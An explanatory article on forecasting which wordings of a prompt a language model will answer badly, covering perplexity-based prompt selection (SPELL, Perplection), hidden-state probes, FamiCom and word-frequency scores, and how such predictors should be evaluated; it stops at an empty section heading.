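# Predicting which prompts will perform badly before running them

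## What it means to predict a bad prompt

A prompt is the text that a person or program gives a language model. The same request can be worded in many ways, and the wording can determine whether the answer is right. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from PromptSET, its dataset of trivia questions in ten wordings each. Llama 3.1 answered "Sudan's confluence" when asked "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?" It correctly answered "Khartoum" when asked "At which geographical location do the Blue and White Niles meet". Most people would have expected the wording that asks for a city to work better.

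Predicting a bad prompt means identifying, before the model answers, wording that will fail. Someone with a single question and no answer key cannot try ten wordings and keep the best, because they have nothing to score the answers against. With a warning beforehand, they would at least know to reword the prompt.

A phrasing is one wording of a request, and two phrasings are paraphrases if they ask for the same thing. A case is a request and all its phrasings. The worst prompt of a case is the tested phrasing on which a given model scores lowest. Nobody can test every wording, so in practice "worst" tends to mean the worst of about ten.

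Whether two phrasings ask for the same thing is a judgement call. A strict judge might reject the Nile pair, since "geographical location" doesn't specifically ask for a city. Razavi and colleagues require two phrasings to express the same information need and have a similarity above a threshold. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), a paper on generating paraphrases, has stricter rules that forbid a paraphrase from adding a condition or changing any key fact, including location. Answers can still change when a judge has approved the rewrite. *perturber* (2026), which describes a service for rewriting text without changing its meaning, lists twelve cases on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, where the answer went from right to wrong even though a separate model had rated the two phrasings equivalent.

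### How a model reads a prompt

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and swaps each token for a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Qwen3-32B, one of the models studied in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), has 64 layers. Each layer revises the vector at every position using the vectors at earlier positions, so the vector at "meet" comes to carry information about the Niles. The model uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

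A forward pass is one trip through the model's layers. To write an answer, the model picks a next token, appends it and runs again until the answer is complete. Reading a prompt takes one pass, while writing a long answer takes thousands. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) let a reasoning model write up to 32,768 tokens per olympiad problem. Avoiding this computation is much of the appeal of forecasting from the prompt alone.

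A hidden state is the vector at one layer and one token position. A 20-token prompt in a 64-layer model produces 1,280 of them, each thousands of numbers long. People can't interpret these by eye, so researchers use probes, which are small classifiers or regressors trained to predict one property from hidden states. To build a probe that predicts success, they run the model on many questions with known answers, save a hidden state *h* for each question, and record whether the model got it right. They then fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* is high for the successes and low for the failures. Scoring a new question takes only a forward pass and this calculation. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) take *h* from the last few tokens before the model starts to write, and test different layers and positions to find which works best.

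In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) compares a probe to a stethoscope. The comparison is apt because a working probe shows only that the information is present in the hidden states, not that the model uses it.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how expected a text is to a model. While reading, the model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability:

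perplexity = exp( −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N )

N is the number of tokens, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually appeared. For example, if three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079. Their average is 1.386, so the perplexity is exp(1.386), or 4. A model that assigned equal probability to four tokens at every step would have the same perplexity.

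Low perplexity means the text is predictable to the model. Ishraq and colleagues leave off the exponential and use the average negative log probability, which they call familiarity. It ranks prompts in the same order as perplexity.

A prompt's perplexity is calculated only from the prompt's own tokens, not from the answer, so whether ordinary-sounding questions get better answers has to be tested. Perplexity also averages over tokens, which hides which ones were improbable. In a ten-token question, one word whose probability falls from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the perplexity by 58%, even if the other tokens' probabilities stay the same. For this reason, *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) records the values token by token. When two prompts differ in only a few words, this makes it possible to check whether those words account for the gap in perplexity.

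### What each signal needs

A pre-execution signal is a quantity available before the model has responded to a prompt and the response has been scored. The idea is older than language models. Researchers who predict how well a search query will perform distinguish methods that look only at the query from methods that look at the documents it returns. Razavi and colleagues point out that only the query-only methods carry over to prompts, because a language model doesn't return a list of documents to inspect.

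The least demanding signals use only the prompt's text: its length, its rare words, or the output of a separate text classifier. They require no access to the model that will answer, though a classifier must first be trained on earlier prompts whose answers someone has scored. A simple property of the text, such as length, also has the same value for every model. This is a limitation if different models do badly on different wordings, and *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) found that they mostly do.

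Measuring perplexity or hidden states requires the model to process the prompt once, without generating anything. Both are therefore fully pre-execution signals, but they require access to the model's probabilities or internals. Self-assessment means asking the model whether it can answer a prompt, or which of two prompts would serve it better. This also happens before the answer, but the model has to write a short reply about the prompt, and Lugoloobi and colleagues consider that overhead too high for deciding which model should handle a query.

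Other signals require the model to read a reference phrasing as well as the original. Hu and colleagues run a question and its rewrite through the model and measure how far apart the hidden states are, which doesn't require an answer to the rewrite. But their predictor also uses the margin by which the model's score for the correct option exceeds its score for the highest-scoring wrong option on the original wording. Computing that margin requires the answer key, and someone who already has the key has little use for a prediction.

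Answer probabilities over a set of unlabelled inputs fit the definition most loosely. When the possible answers are fixed, say "positive" and "negative", the model assigns a probability to each option after reading an input. One can run a candidate instruction over a batch of inputs without knowing the correct answers and look at how those probabilities spread. But the most probable option is the model's answer, so the model has in effect executed the prompt on every input, and only the scoring is missing. The same is true of the version in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which takes the probability *p* of an option under each paraphrase of one question and keeps either the mean or the largest value of 1 − *p*.

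Even a carefully designed study can take its measurement too late. Kirin set out to use the text before the final-answer line to predict whether a model's answer would be right. A later audit found that 871 of 1,557 answers had stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe may have been judging a conclusion it could already read instead of predicting one. Kirin's newer test uses only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excludes answers that have committed to a conclusion by then. This is a real forecast, but it can't be made before running the prompt because it requires the model to start responding.

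### Three targets

Work on "prompt quality" has at least three different goals, and a small table of invented numbers helps distinguish them. Each number is the percentage of attempts a model gets right.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 75 | 95 | 85 | 85 |
| Middling question | 45 | 70 | 50 | 55 |
| Hard question | 30 | 9 | 21 | 20 |
| Average | 50 | 58 | 52 | |

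One goal is to find the best task-level instruction, a wording reused over many inputs of one task and scored by its average over them. In the table, this is the column with the best average, wording 2. *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (Gonen, Iyer and colleagues, 2022) works at this level. For example, it pairs the instruction "What is this article about?" with 1,000 different news articles and averages both perplexity and performance over all of them. The average is the right measure for someone with a million articles to sort, but wording 2 is the worst choice available for a person with the hard question.

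Another goal is to find the questions a model will fail, which means ranking the rows. Lugoloobi and colleagues have their smaller models answer each question 50 times to estimate its success rate. They then train probes to predict that rate, with the aim of sending hard questions to a stronger model. They keep each question in its original wording, so the study doesn't measure the effect of rewording.

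The goal closest to the Nile example is to find the worst wording of one question, which means comparing cells within a row. Cao and colleagues argue for this goal because real users usually write a single query rather than a general instruction followed by a separate input, and no test set exists for tuning that query. In the table, the worst wording is wording 1 for the easy and middling questions and wording 2 for the hard one.

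Ishraq and colleagues predict which problems are fragile, a related goal that is easy to confuse with finding the worst phrasing. They start from problems that a model always solves in the original form, and test each against several kinds of rewrite, one of which adds a contradiction and so isn't a paraphrase. A problem counts as robust if no kind of rewrite lowers accuracy by more than 10 points, and as fragile if at least one lowers it by 25 or more. Although the definition involves rewording, the label applies to the problem and all its versions together. The label also seems to hold across models. Among four open models, the labels agreed in all 20 pairs where two models had a label for the same problem. A user with a perfect predictor of fragility would know which questions to worry about, but still not which wording to avoid.

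### Scoring a predictor

Three measures are common in this research. Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line describes the relation, while Spearman correlation compares only rank orders. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs of phrasings that a predictor puts in the right order, and random guessing would score 50%. AUROC is the probability that a predictor rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

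Predicting a bad prompt means different things depending on which prompts are compared. Between-question prediction means telling questions a model will get right from questions it will get wrong, while within-question prediction means telling good phrasings of the same question from bad ones.

Suppose a predictor gives every wording of a question the same value, the row average from the table (85, 55 or 20). Its correlation with the true scores across the nine cells is 0.94, and its AUROC is 0.95 if a score of 60 or more counts as a success. But it can't rank the wordings of a question, so its pairwise accuracy within questions is 50%, the same as chance. Now suppose a second predictor ranks the three wordings of each question perfectly, from 1 to 3, but has no information about difficulty. Its pairwise accuracy within questions is 100%, but its AUROC over the nine cells is only 0.65. Someone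 choosing between the two by AUROC would pick the first, even though only the second can identify the worst wording of each question.

This happens with real signals too. On Qwen3-32B, the margin that Hu and colleagues compute predicts with an AUROC of 0.869 which rewrites will turn a correct answer into a wrong one. But they compute it from the original wording, so all six rewrites of a question have the same margin, and it cannot be used to rank them.

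When a predictor of bad prompts seems to work, it is usually because it detects question difficulty. Kirin compares this to a teacher who bets against the student on every hard problem and usually wins without ever having to look at the student's work. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the share of correct answers ranged from 62.2% in one category of question to 19.5% in another. A probe on the hidden states predicted correctness only 2.4 points better than the strongest baseline built from features of the prompt, such as its category, and that gain was within the noise.

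Holding the question fixed removes this confound. Kirin paired a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, and the probe scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. But both answers in each pair came from the same wording, and a test for the worst prompt has to compare two wordings of one question. PromptSET could support such a test, but its published benchmark scores pool all phrasings of all questions, so a predictor gets credit for recognising hard questions as well as bad wordings.

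## Perplexity across whole tasks: the 2022 study by Gonen and colleagues

Gonen and colleagues ran each prompt for a task on the same 1,000 inputs, so differences in question difficulty couldn't distort the comparison between prompts. One task was AG News, in which the model identifies the topic of a news article. With the prompt "What is this piece of news regarding?", OPT 175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, chose the right topic for 40.9% of the articles. Changing only the wording, to "What is the most accurate label for this news article?", raised its accuracy to 71.2%.

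### The hypothesis

Gonen and colleagues proposed that a prompt works better the more familiar its language is to the model. They reasoned that wording that appeared often in training is more likely to help the model extract the relevant information. The claim applies only on average, and only to reasonable English prompts that describe the task. It would not hold for unrelated text, since a common remark about the weather has low perplexity but does not help a model sort news.

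The direct test would be to count how often each prompt occurs in the training data. Gonen and colleagues tried this with their 108 AG News prompts and found only 9 word for word in OPT's data. The other 99 had a count of zero, so they can't be ranked this way. Exact matching also misses close variants, and for many models the training data isn't public.

They therefore used perplexity as a stand-in. A model tends to give low perplexity to text that resembles its training data, even if the data did not include that exact text, and computing perplexity requires only the model. But perplexity depends on things other than familiarity, such as length and punctuation.

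### Perplection, a forerunner

A few months earlier, Lu, Zhu and colleagues had tried a similar idea in *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022), using BERT and RoBERTa, older models that fill in blanks. To classify a review, they put a short template with a blank in front of it, such as "___ pleased." If the model gave "very" a higher probability than "not" in the blank, they classified the review as positive.

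Their method, Perplection, picks a template for each review separately. For each template, it fills the blank with each of the two words and averages the perplexity of the two resulting texts. It then puts the template with the lowest average in front of that review. In a pilot on Chinese shopping reviews, the "pleased" template had a mean perplexity of 14.07 and an accuracy of 73.1%. A template with "good" in place of "pleased" had a mean perplexity of 18.45 and an accuracy of 55.7%, and a nonsense template about colours had 28.56 and 50.5%.

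Perplection did better than a random choice of handwritten template on all eight Chinese datasets with RoBERTa and on seven with BERT. With automatically generated templates, it did better in only 11 of 16 comparisons. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the generated templates being too similar to differ much in perplexity.

Perplection was better at avoiding bad templates than at finding the best one. On four sentiment datasets with RoBERTa, it picked the second-best template about 60% of the time and the best about 10%, and it almost never picked templates with near-chance accuracy. This is encouraging for predicting bad prompts, but there were only seven templates to choose from. Lu and colleagues also ranked the templates by accuracy over whole datasets, so the result doesn't show that the chosen template suited the particular review.

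### How the experiment worked

Gonen and colleagues started with 4 to 13 handwritten prompts per task. They asked GPT-3 to paraphrase each one, using seven differently worded requests, then translated the results into other languages and back into English to get more variants. For AG News, paraphrasing increased the number of prompts from 4 to 23, and translation increased it to 108. The final sets ranged from 94 prompts for recognising emotions in messages to 178 for judging film reviews.

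Gonen and colleagues tested OPT at three sizes (1.3, 30 and 175 billion parameters) and Bloom, a multilingual model with 176 billion. Two of the tasks, translating an English word and giving its opposite, required a one-word answer. The other seven were classification tasks, in which the prompt followed the input and ended with a list of the possible answers.

The perplexity of a prompt was the perplexity of the input and prompt together, without the correct answer, averaged over the 1,000 inputs. They included the input to tie the prompt to its task. This has a side effect in the classification tasks. Because the model reads from left to right, the article's tokens get the same probabilities whatever question follows. Let *A* be the sum of the negative log probabilities over the article's *n* tokens, and *B* the same sum over the prompt's *m* tokens. Then:

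perplexity = exp( (A + B) / (n + m) )

Only *B* and *m* change from prompt to prompt. Suppose an article has 40 tokens with an average negative log probability of 3, and the question's tokens average 2. An 8-token question gives a perplexity of 17.0, while a 16-token question gives 15.1. The longer question looks more familiar even though its tokens are no more predictable, because the article's less predictable tokens make up a smaller share of the input.

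Lu and colleagues had encountered the same problem in a more extreme form. Putting a long string of nonsense in front of a short, fluent sentence lowered its perplexity from 17.21 to 5.85, so they used templates of similar length. Gonen and colleagues instead repeated their analysis with prompt length in place of perplexity and found only weak correlations, almost none significant. Length alone therefore doesn't explain their results, though it may contribute to some of them.

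### The correlations

Gonen and colleagues measured performance in two ways. Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the correct answer got the highest score among the options. The label score is the average log probability the model gave to the correct answer, which can register differences too small to change which option wins. If the hypothesis holds, both should correlate negatively with perplexity. These are the Pearson correlations for the two largest models:

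| Task | OPT 175B, label score | OPT 175B, accuracy | Bloom, label score | Bloom, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | −0.63 | −0.77 | −0.62 | −0.44 |
| DBpedia (text topics) | −0.50 | −0.51 | −0.47 | −0.35 |
| Newspop (news topics) | −0.24 | −0.20 | −0.50 | −0.59 |
| Emotion | −0.14 | −0.30 | −0.33 | −0.48 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | −0.15 | −0.04 | 0.07 | −0.25 |
| Tweet Offensive | −0.19 | 0.18 | 0.14 | −0.20 |
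| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.04 | −0.08 |
| Antonyms | −0.41 | n/a | −0.37 | n/a |

Most of the correlations are negative, as predicted, but they vary widely in size. If perplexity and accuracy were jointly normal, the correlation of −0.77 for AG News would mean that the prompt with lower perplexity is the more accurate one in about 78% of pairs. For Newspop on the same model, the correlation of −0.20 would mean about 56%, only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance.

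On IMDB, OPT 175B gave the correct label a higher probability when the prompt was less familiar, the reverse of the expected relation. The correlation was +0.35 and statistically significant. On CoLA, perplexity was almost unrelated to OPT 175B's accuracy. This may be because the model could barely do the task, with an average accuracy of 47.7% over all the CoLA prompts, and so had little skill for a better prompt to bring out.

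The correlations are similar but generally weaker for the smaller OPT models. Across all four models and seven classification tasks, 23 of the 28 correlations between perplexity and accuracy are negative. Only six are as strong as −0.5, and three of those are for AG News. The paper's opening figure shows AG News, so a reader who remembers only that plot will overestimate how well perplexity predicts accuracy on other tasks.

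The results for word translation look more consistent. On OPT 175B, the Pearson correlation between perplexity and label score lies between −0.44 and −0.48 for all nine target languages. On Bloom, it ranges from −0.24 for Catalan to −0.54 for Russian. But the nine results are closer to one experiment repeated than to nine independent tests, because the prompts differ only in the name of the language. On OPT 175B, two languages shared on average 8.6 of their 10 lowest-perplexity prompts and 7 of their 10 best-scoring ones.

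Garbled paraphrases could also have produced these results, since they would have high perplexity and perform poorly. To check, Gonen and colleagues had other researchers mark unreasonable prompts for translation and AG News, then removed those prompts. The translation correlations barely changed. For AG News, the Pearson correlation with the label score went from −0.63 to −0.62, but the Spearman correlation weakened from −0.68 to −0.54.

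### The quotation marks

When Gonen and colleagues plotted the translation prompts, the points fell into two groups. One group put quotation marks around the words, as in:

The word for "dog" in French is "

Half of the twelve handwritten translation prompts had quotation marks and half didn't, and their paraphrases were split the same way. In every language, prompts with quotation marks tended to have lower perplexity and better scores.

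This is a confounding feature, meaning that it affects both quantities and so makes them move together. The open quotation mark at the end plausibly helps for a reason unrelated to familiarity, by signaling that a single word should come next rather than, for example, an article or the start of an explanation. If so, a prompt's low perplexity would partly indicate that it has the marks.

Comparing prompts with quotation marks only to each other, and likewise those without, removes the effect of the marks. Among prompts with quotation marks, OPT 175B's correlations shrank to between −0.28 and −0.38, though nearly all remained significant. Among those without, the correlations were weaker still. So perplexity still predicts performance somewhat after accounting for punctuation, but less well than the overall correlations suggest. Someone whose prompts all use quotation marks should expect a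 smaller correlation than the overall one.

Revealing this feature took a scatter plot, even though it was unusually easy to see. Other features could have the same effect in the classification tasks, where the prompts vary in many ways at once. For instance, the five lowest-perplexity AG News prompts for OPT 175B all ask which section of a newspaper the article would appear in. These prompts might perform better because their wording is familiar, or because newspaper sections match the answer options (world, sports, business, science and technology) unusually well.

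### SPELL

Gonen and colleagues turned the correlation into a way of choosing prompts, which they called SPELL, for Selecting Prompts by Estimating LM Likelihood. It has four steps:

1. Write a few prompts for the task by hand.
2. Expand them by paraphrasing and back-translation.
3. Compute each prompt's perplexity, averaged over a sample of inputs such as 1,000.
4. Keep the few prompts with the lowest perplexity, for example three.

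No step requires a correct answer, which is the method's main attraction, though choosing by the model's answer probabilities shares it.

To test SPELL, they compared the average accuracy of the three chosen prompts with that of the handwritten ones. The table also includes the average over all prompts for the task, which is the expected accuracy of a random pick from the expanded set.

| Task | OPT 175B: handwritten | SPELL | All prompts | Bloom: handwritten | SPELL | All prompts |
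|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 48.5 | 51.7 | 47.7 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| Newspop | 70.4 | 80.6 | 66.4 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 78.9 |
| AG News | 61.9 | 68.4 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 51.0 | 50.3 |
| IMDB | 88.9 | 90.4 | 86.2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 89.3 |
| DBpedia | 51.7 | 46.0 | 46.7 | 30.2 | 31.2 | 27.2 |
| Emotion | 22.6 | 21.6 | 16.4 | 32.1 | 35.8 | 29.3 |
| Tweet Offensive | 50.6 | 48.4 | 51.3 | 40.8 | 48.6 | 41.6 |

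On average, SPELL scored 1.8 points higher than the handwritten prompts with OPT and 2.3 points higher with Bloom. Most of the OPT gain comes from Newspop, and without it the average gain falls to about 0.3 points. SPELL gained more over a random pick from the expanded set, about 5 points with OPT and 6 with Bloom, because the automatic paraphrases added in its second step were usually worse than the handwritten prompts. Much of that larger gain therefore only offset the harm from adding the paraphrases.

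The largest loss was 12.5 points, for AG News on Bloom. The correlation was −0.44, one of the stronger ones, yet the three chosen prompts scored only 0.7 points above the average of all 108. For DBpedia on OPT 175B, the correlation was −0.51, but the chosen prompts did slightly worse than a random pick. For IMDB on OPT 175B, the correlation had the wrong sign, but the chosen prompts scored 4 points above average. A correlation summarises the whole range of prompts, so it can be strong even if perplexity is uninformative at the end of the ranking that someone wants to use.

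Choosing prompts by low perplexity can also favour a more ordinary question over the right one. Every handwritten prompt for Tweet Offensive is about whether the tweet is offensive or should be removed, but the lowest-perplexity prompt for OPT 175B was "If someone said this to you, would you be offended?" For IMDB, "What do you think of the movie?" had the third-lowest perplexity. Both questions sound natural, but they call for a personal reaction instead of a judgement about the text.

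The three chosen prompts also varied less in accuracy than the handwritten ones. Their average standard deviation was 5.07 points with OPT and 2.6 with Bloom, compared with 6.86 and 7.47 for the handwritten prompts. When Gonen and colleagues kept as many low-perplexity prompts as there were handwritten ones, the averages for the low-perplexity prompts rose to 6.32 and 3.78. For OPT, most of the extra stability therefore came from keeping only three prompts, which were often near-copies of one another.

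### Where models disagree

Across the classification tasks, OPT 175B and Bloom shared an average of 7.1 of their 10 lowest-perplexity prompts, but only 3.1 of their 10 most accurate ones. Two random sets of 10 from a pool of 100 would share one prompt on average, so the overlap in accurate prompts was still above chance.

Perplexity therefore has much the same limitation as prompt length: it can't account for a wording that suits one model and not another.

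### Does the link hold for other prompts and models?

Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, averaged perplexity in the same way, but over prompts they wrote by hand, changing one grammatical feature or word at a time. They found no consistent link between perplexity and accuracy across five models. For OPT 30B on IMDB, they found a Spearman correlation of −0.37, where Gonen and colleagues had found +0.22. The model and dataset were the same, so the sign appears to depend on which prompts are in the set.

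The best evidence in favour comes from an experiment that deliberately changed perplexity. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Monotonic Paraphrasing Improves Generalization of Language Model Prompting*, built a rewriter that chooses each next word by combining its probability as part of a paraphrase with its probability under the model that will run the prompt. On two newer models, Mistral-7B and Starling-7B, the rewritten prompts beat the originals in 10 of 14 combinations of model and task. Ordinary paraphrases had higher perplexity and mostly did worse than the originals, but they also tended to stray further from the original text, so lost meaning may explain some of their worse performance.

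The same experiment shows why the restriction to reasonable prompts is needed. When Liu and colleagues gave too much weight to low perplexity, an instruction to classify the sentiment of a text turned into "Determine the remainder when 101 is divided by 10". The new instruction had a perplexity of 4.53, by far the lowest of the versions they listed.

Liu and colleagues also reran SPELL. On Mistral-7B, its prompts beat the originals on four of seven tasks but scored 18 points lower on CoLA. On Starling-7B, they did worse than the originals on CoLA, Newspop, IMDB, DBpedia and Tweet Offensive. The comparison is not quite fair to SPELL, because the originals were longer task definitions rather than short questions. For AG News, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was slightly positive on both models, at 0.19 and 0.16. Each figure comes from only a handful of averages, too few to show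 that the relation has reversed, but neither is close to the −0.77.

Perplexity does not always reflect how other parts of a prompt affect performance. *Label Set Optimization via Activation Distribution Kurtosis for Zero-shot Classification* (2024) varied the names of the answer options and found no significant correlation between perplexity and performance on Flan-T5-xl or Llama3-8b. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), moving the instruction from after the input to before it lowered accuracy on AG News for all five instruction-tuned models in the main test, by as much as 47 points. Gonen and colleagues always put the instruction after the input in classification tasks, so they could not have observed this effect.

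OPT and Bloom are base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Their scores are now dated, and familiarity may have less effect on models trained on many kinds of request. Researchers still use the finding. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) cites it as evidence that properties of a prompt can predict a model's behaviour, while *FamiCom* (2024) argues that familiarity needs to be combined with a measure of the query's complexity.

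### From a task to a single request

Gonen and colleagues did not directly test whether perplexity can identify the worst prompt, even for a whole task. They tested selecting low-perplexity prompts but ran no matching test for high-perplexity ones. They examined the tenth of prompts with the highest perplexity only to check that the prompts made sense. For CoLA on OPT 175B, the five highest-perplexity prompts include "Is this example correct English?", which seems like a reasonable prompt.

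These results are even less informative about a single request. The prompt with the best average score can fail on a particular article, and a correlation between averages would look the same whether the good wordings helped a little on every article or helped on most and hurt on the rest.

Studies that compute perplexity for individual questions don't settle the matter, because they usually compare different questions rather than phrasings of the same one. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* (2025) found that Qwen and Llama models more often solved maths problems whose text had low perplexity. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) used entropy, a related measure of how uncertain the model is while reading, and found almost no relation with accuracy on three maths benchmarks (average Spearman correlation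 0.07). Cao and colleagues compared phrasings of the same query and could not reproduce the link between low perplexity and better answers.

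## Word frequency and complexity as substitutes for perplexity

A prompt can have high perplexity because its content doesn't fit the context, its language is ungrammatical, it is grammatical but makes little sense, or its content is reasonable but rare (Wang and Shi, 2025, *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*). Perplexity combines all of these into one number, which doesn't directly measure how hard the request is. Three studies have tried to separate these factors. One adds a measure of difficulty, one varies the logic of a question, and one replaces perplexity with word frequency.

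### Adding complexity to familiarity

In *FamiCom*, Bangzheng Li and colleagues argue that familiarity predicts performance only among questions of similar complexity. As an example, they compare two questions that are about equally familiar to Mistral-7B. The first, which a model can answer from memory, asks whose moral obligations a certain philosopher is most interested in. The second asks for a film similar to *The Lion King*, *Monsters, Inc.*, *Catch Me If You Can* and *Minority Report*, so the model has to work out what the four films have in common and compare each option with that.

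Li and colleagues measure familiarity by perplexity and by the average similarity among the vectors of the 20 tokens the model found least likely. They use these tokens on the theory that the least likely tokens carry the important information.

Complexity is the number of steps a problem takes, as estimated by the model itself. Li and colleagues ask for this number directly, ask again after showing some worked examples, or have the model write the solution as a simple program and count the operations. They then combine the two quantities:

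FamiCom = f^a · c^(−b)

Here *f* is familiarity, *c* is complexity, and *a* and *b* are positive constants. A search for good values gave 1 for both, so FamiCom is familiarity divided by complexity.

To test the formula, Li and colleagues took 200 questions from each of 28 multiple-choice tasks and put three worked examples from other tasks in front of each question. This produced about 100,000 pairings of questions and examples, which they ran on Mistral-7B. Familiarity had a Spearman correlation of 0.426 with accuracy, the inverse of complexity had 0.695, and FamiCom had 0.848. Most of FamiCom's predictive power therefore came from complexity. The familiarity figure is for the version based on vector similarity, which correlated better with accuracy than the version based on perplexity.

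These are probably correlations between averages, not between individual prompts. With 100,000 data points, a correlation of 0.426 would have a p-value indistinguishable from zero. The reported p-value of 0.002 corresponds to about 50 points, each averaging about 2,000 pairings. Averaging removes most of the noise, so the correlation for single prompts is likely to be much lower.

Complexity also can't help much in choosing a wording. If two phrasings of a question take the same number of steps, *c* is the same for both, so FamiCom ranks them by familiarity alone, the weaker of its two parts. The model might estimate different numbers of steps for different wordings, but the main experiment didn't include reworded questions.

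A smaller experiment did compare wordings, though only of task-level instructions. For each of five classification tasks, Li and colleagues took an expert's instruction and four GPT-4 rewrites. Choosing among the five by FamiCom raised average accuracy by 4.6 points over the expert's instruction, compared with 3.3 points for SPELL, which picks the instruction with the lowest perplexity. Most of FamiCom's lead over SPELL came from one task, emotion recognition, and SPELL did better on CoLA. Nobody tried choosing by familiarity alone, so it's unclear whether complexity is responsible for the lead.

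### Changing the logic

Wang and Shi wrote 24 logical forms and filled each one with the same 1,000 pairs of everyday events, which gave 24,000 yes-or-no questions. One question is whether "John is reading a book" follows from "Jane is watching a show or John is reading a book" and "Jane isn't watching a show". The forms differ in their pattern of argument and in whether they are about what is, may be or must be true. Half of them are valid and the rest are fallacies.

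Wang and Shi tested ten open models. For each question they computed a soft accuracy, the probability of the correct answer divided by the total probability of "Yes" and "No". They then fitted a mixed-effects model to the valid arguments. This is a regression in which some effects are common to all the data and others vary by group:

soft accuracy ~ modality + argument form + perplexity + (1 + perplexity | language model)

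Modality means the choice between "true", "may" and "must". The part in brackets gives each language model its own baseline and slope for perplexity. The common effects explained 34.2% of the variance in soft accuracy, and including the differences between language models raised this to 54.3%.

Higher perplexity went with lower soft accuracy in all ten models, but the correlation was only −0.09. If the two quantities were jointly normal, the lower-perplexity question in a random pair would have the higher soft accuracy about 53% of the time. The result is statistically significant mainly because there were so many questions.

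The argument form mattered far more. Mixtral 8x7B had a soft accuracy of 0.963 on questions like the one about Jane and John, but 0.023 on modus tollens. An example of modus tollens is concluding that Jane is watching a show from "If Jane isn't watching a show, then John is reading a book" and "John isn't reading a book".

Wang and Shi also made a second version of the dataset with nonsense words, as in "Neva is balaring a montery". This raised the average perplexity from about 10 to about 30 without changing the logic. For many forms, the models' confidence in the right answer stayed roughly level, and the forms that were hard with real words tended to remain hard. The rise in perplexity was therefore a poor guide to how performance would change.

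Most of these comparisons are between different questions rather than different wordings, but one comes close to a paraphrase test. In classical logic, "A or B" means the same as "if not A, then B", so every valid "or" question in the dataset has a counterpart with "if". Switching from "or" to "if" lowers Mixtral's soft accuracy from 96% to 45% but raises Llama 2 70B's from 45% to 68%, where each "if" figure is the average of the published scores for the two valid "if" patterns. A score based only on the text would make the same prediction for both models, so it would have to be wrong for one of them.

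### Counting common words

Word frequency is a score of exactly this kind. Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, propose that among paraphrases of a request, a language model will do best on the one with the most common words. (The first author, Hongyuan Lu, is not the Lu behind Perplection.) They define the frequency of a sentence *x* with *K* words as the geometric mean of the frequencies of its words:

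sfreq(x) = (P(x₁) · P(x₂) · … · P(x_K))^(1/K)

A sentence's frequency score is the reciprocal of its perplexity under a model that ignores context. Replacing one word of a ten-word question with a word 100 times rarer lowers the score by 37%. Word order makes no difference, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same score.

The word frequencies come from public lists, so the method also works for closed models. As an optional refinement, Lu and colleagues ask the target model to continue a set of texts, count the words in its output, and mix these counts with the public frequencies.

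### What the theorems prove

*Adam's Law* includes a mathematical proof, but the proof is about the perplexity of the prompt, not the quality of the answer. Its "loss" is the logarithm of that perplexity. Hongyuan Lu and colleagues break this down as follows:

loss(x) = −ln sfreq(x) + δ + η

The term δ is the model's average error about how common the words are overall. The term η is the average effect of context, which is negative when the surrounding words make each token easier to predict. Let E(x) be an upper limit on the combined size of these two terms for sentence *x*. The main theorem then says that *x* has a lower loss than its paraphrase *x′* if

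ln( sfreq(x) / sfreq(x′) ) > E(x) + E(x′)

The proof assumes that word frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency falls as a power of its rank. It also assumes that the average effect of context is bounded, and that the model's overall probability for every token is close to the token's true frequency. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't guarantee this last assumption, especially for rare words.

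The condition is hard to meet in practice. If context makes the average token ten times more likely in both sentences, η is −2.3 for each, so the right-hand side is at least 4.6. Replacing one word in ten with a word 100 times rarer makes the left-hand side only 0.46. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the sentence with the more common words has the lower loss, though it may well, because context could help both sentences equally.

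Even where the theorem applies, a lower loss on the prompt does not guarantee a better answer. Lu and colleagues call the link between the two an "empirically motivated hypothesis, not a theorem". Gonen and colleagues started from essentially the same hypothesis, and the support for it still comes from experiments.

### Common and rare wordings of the same question

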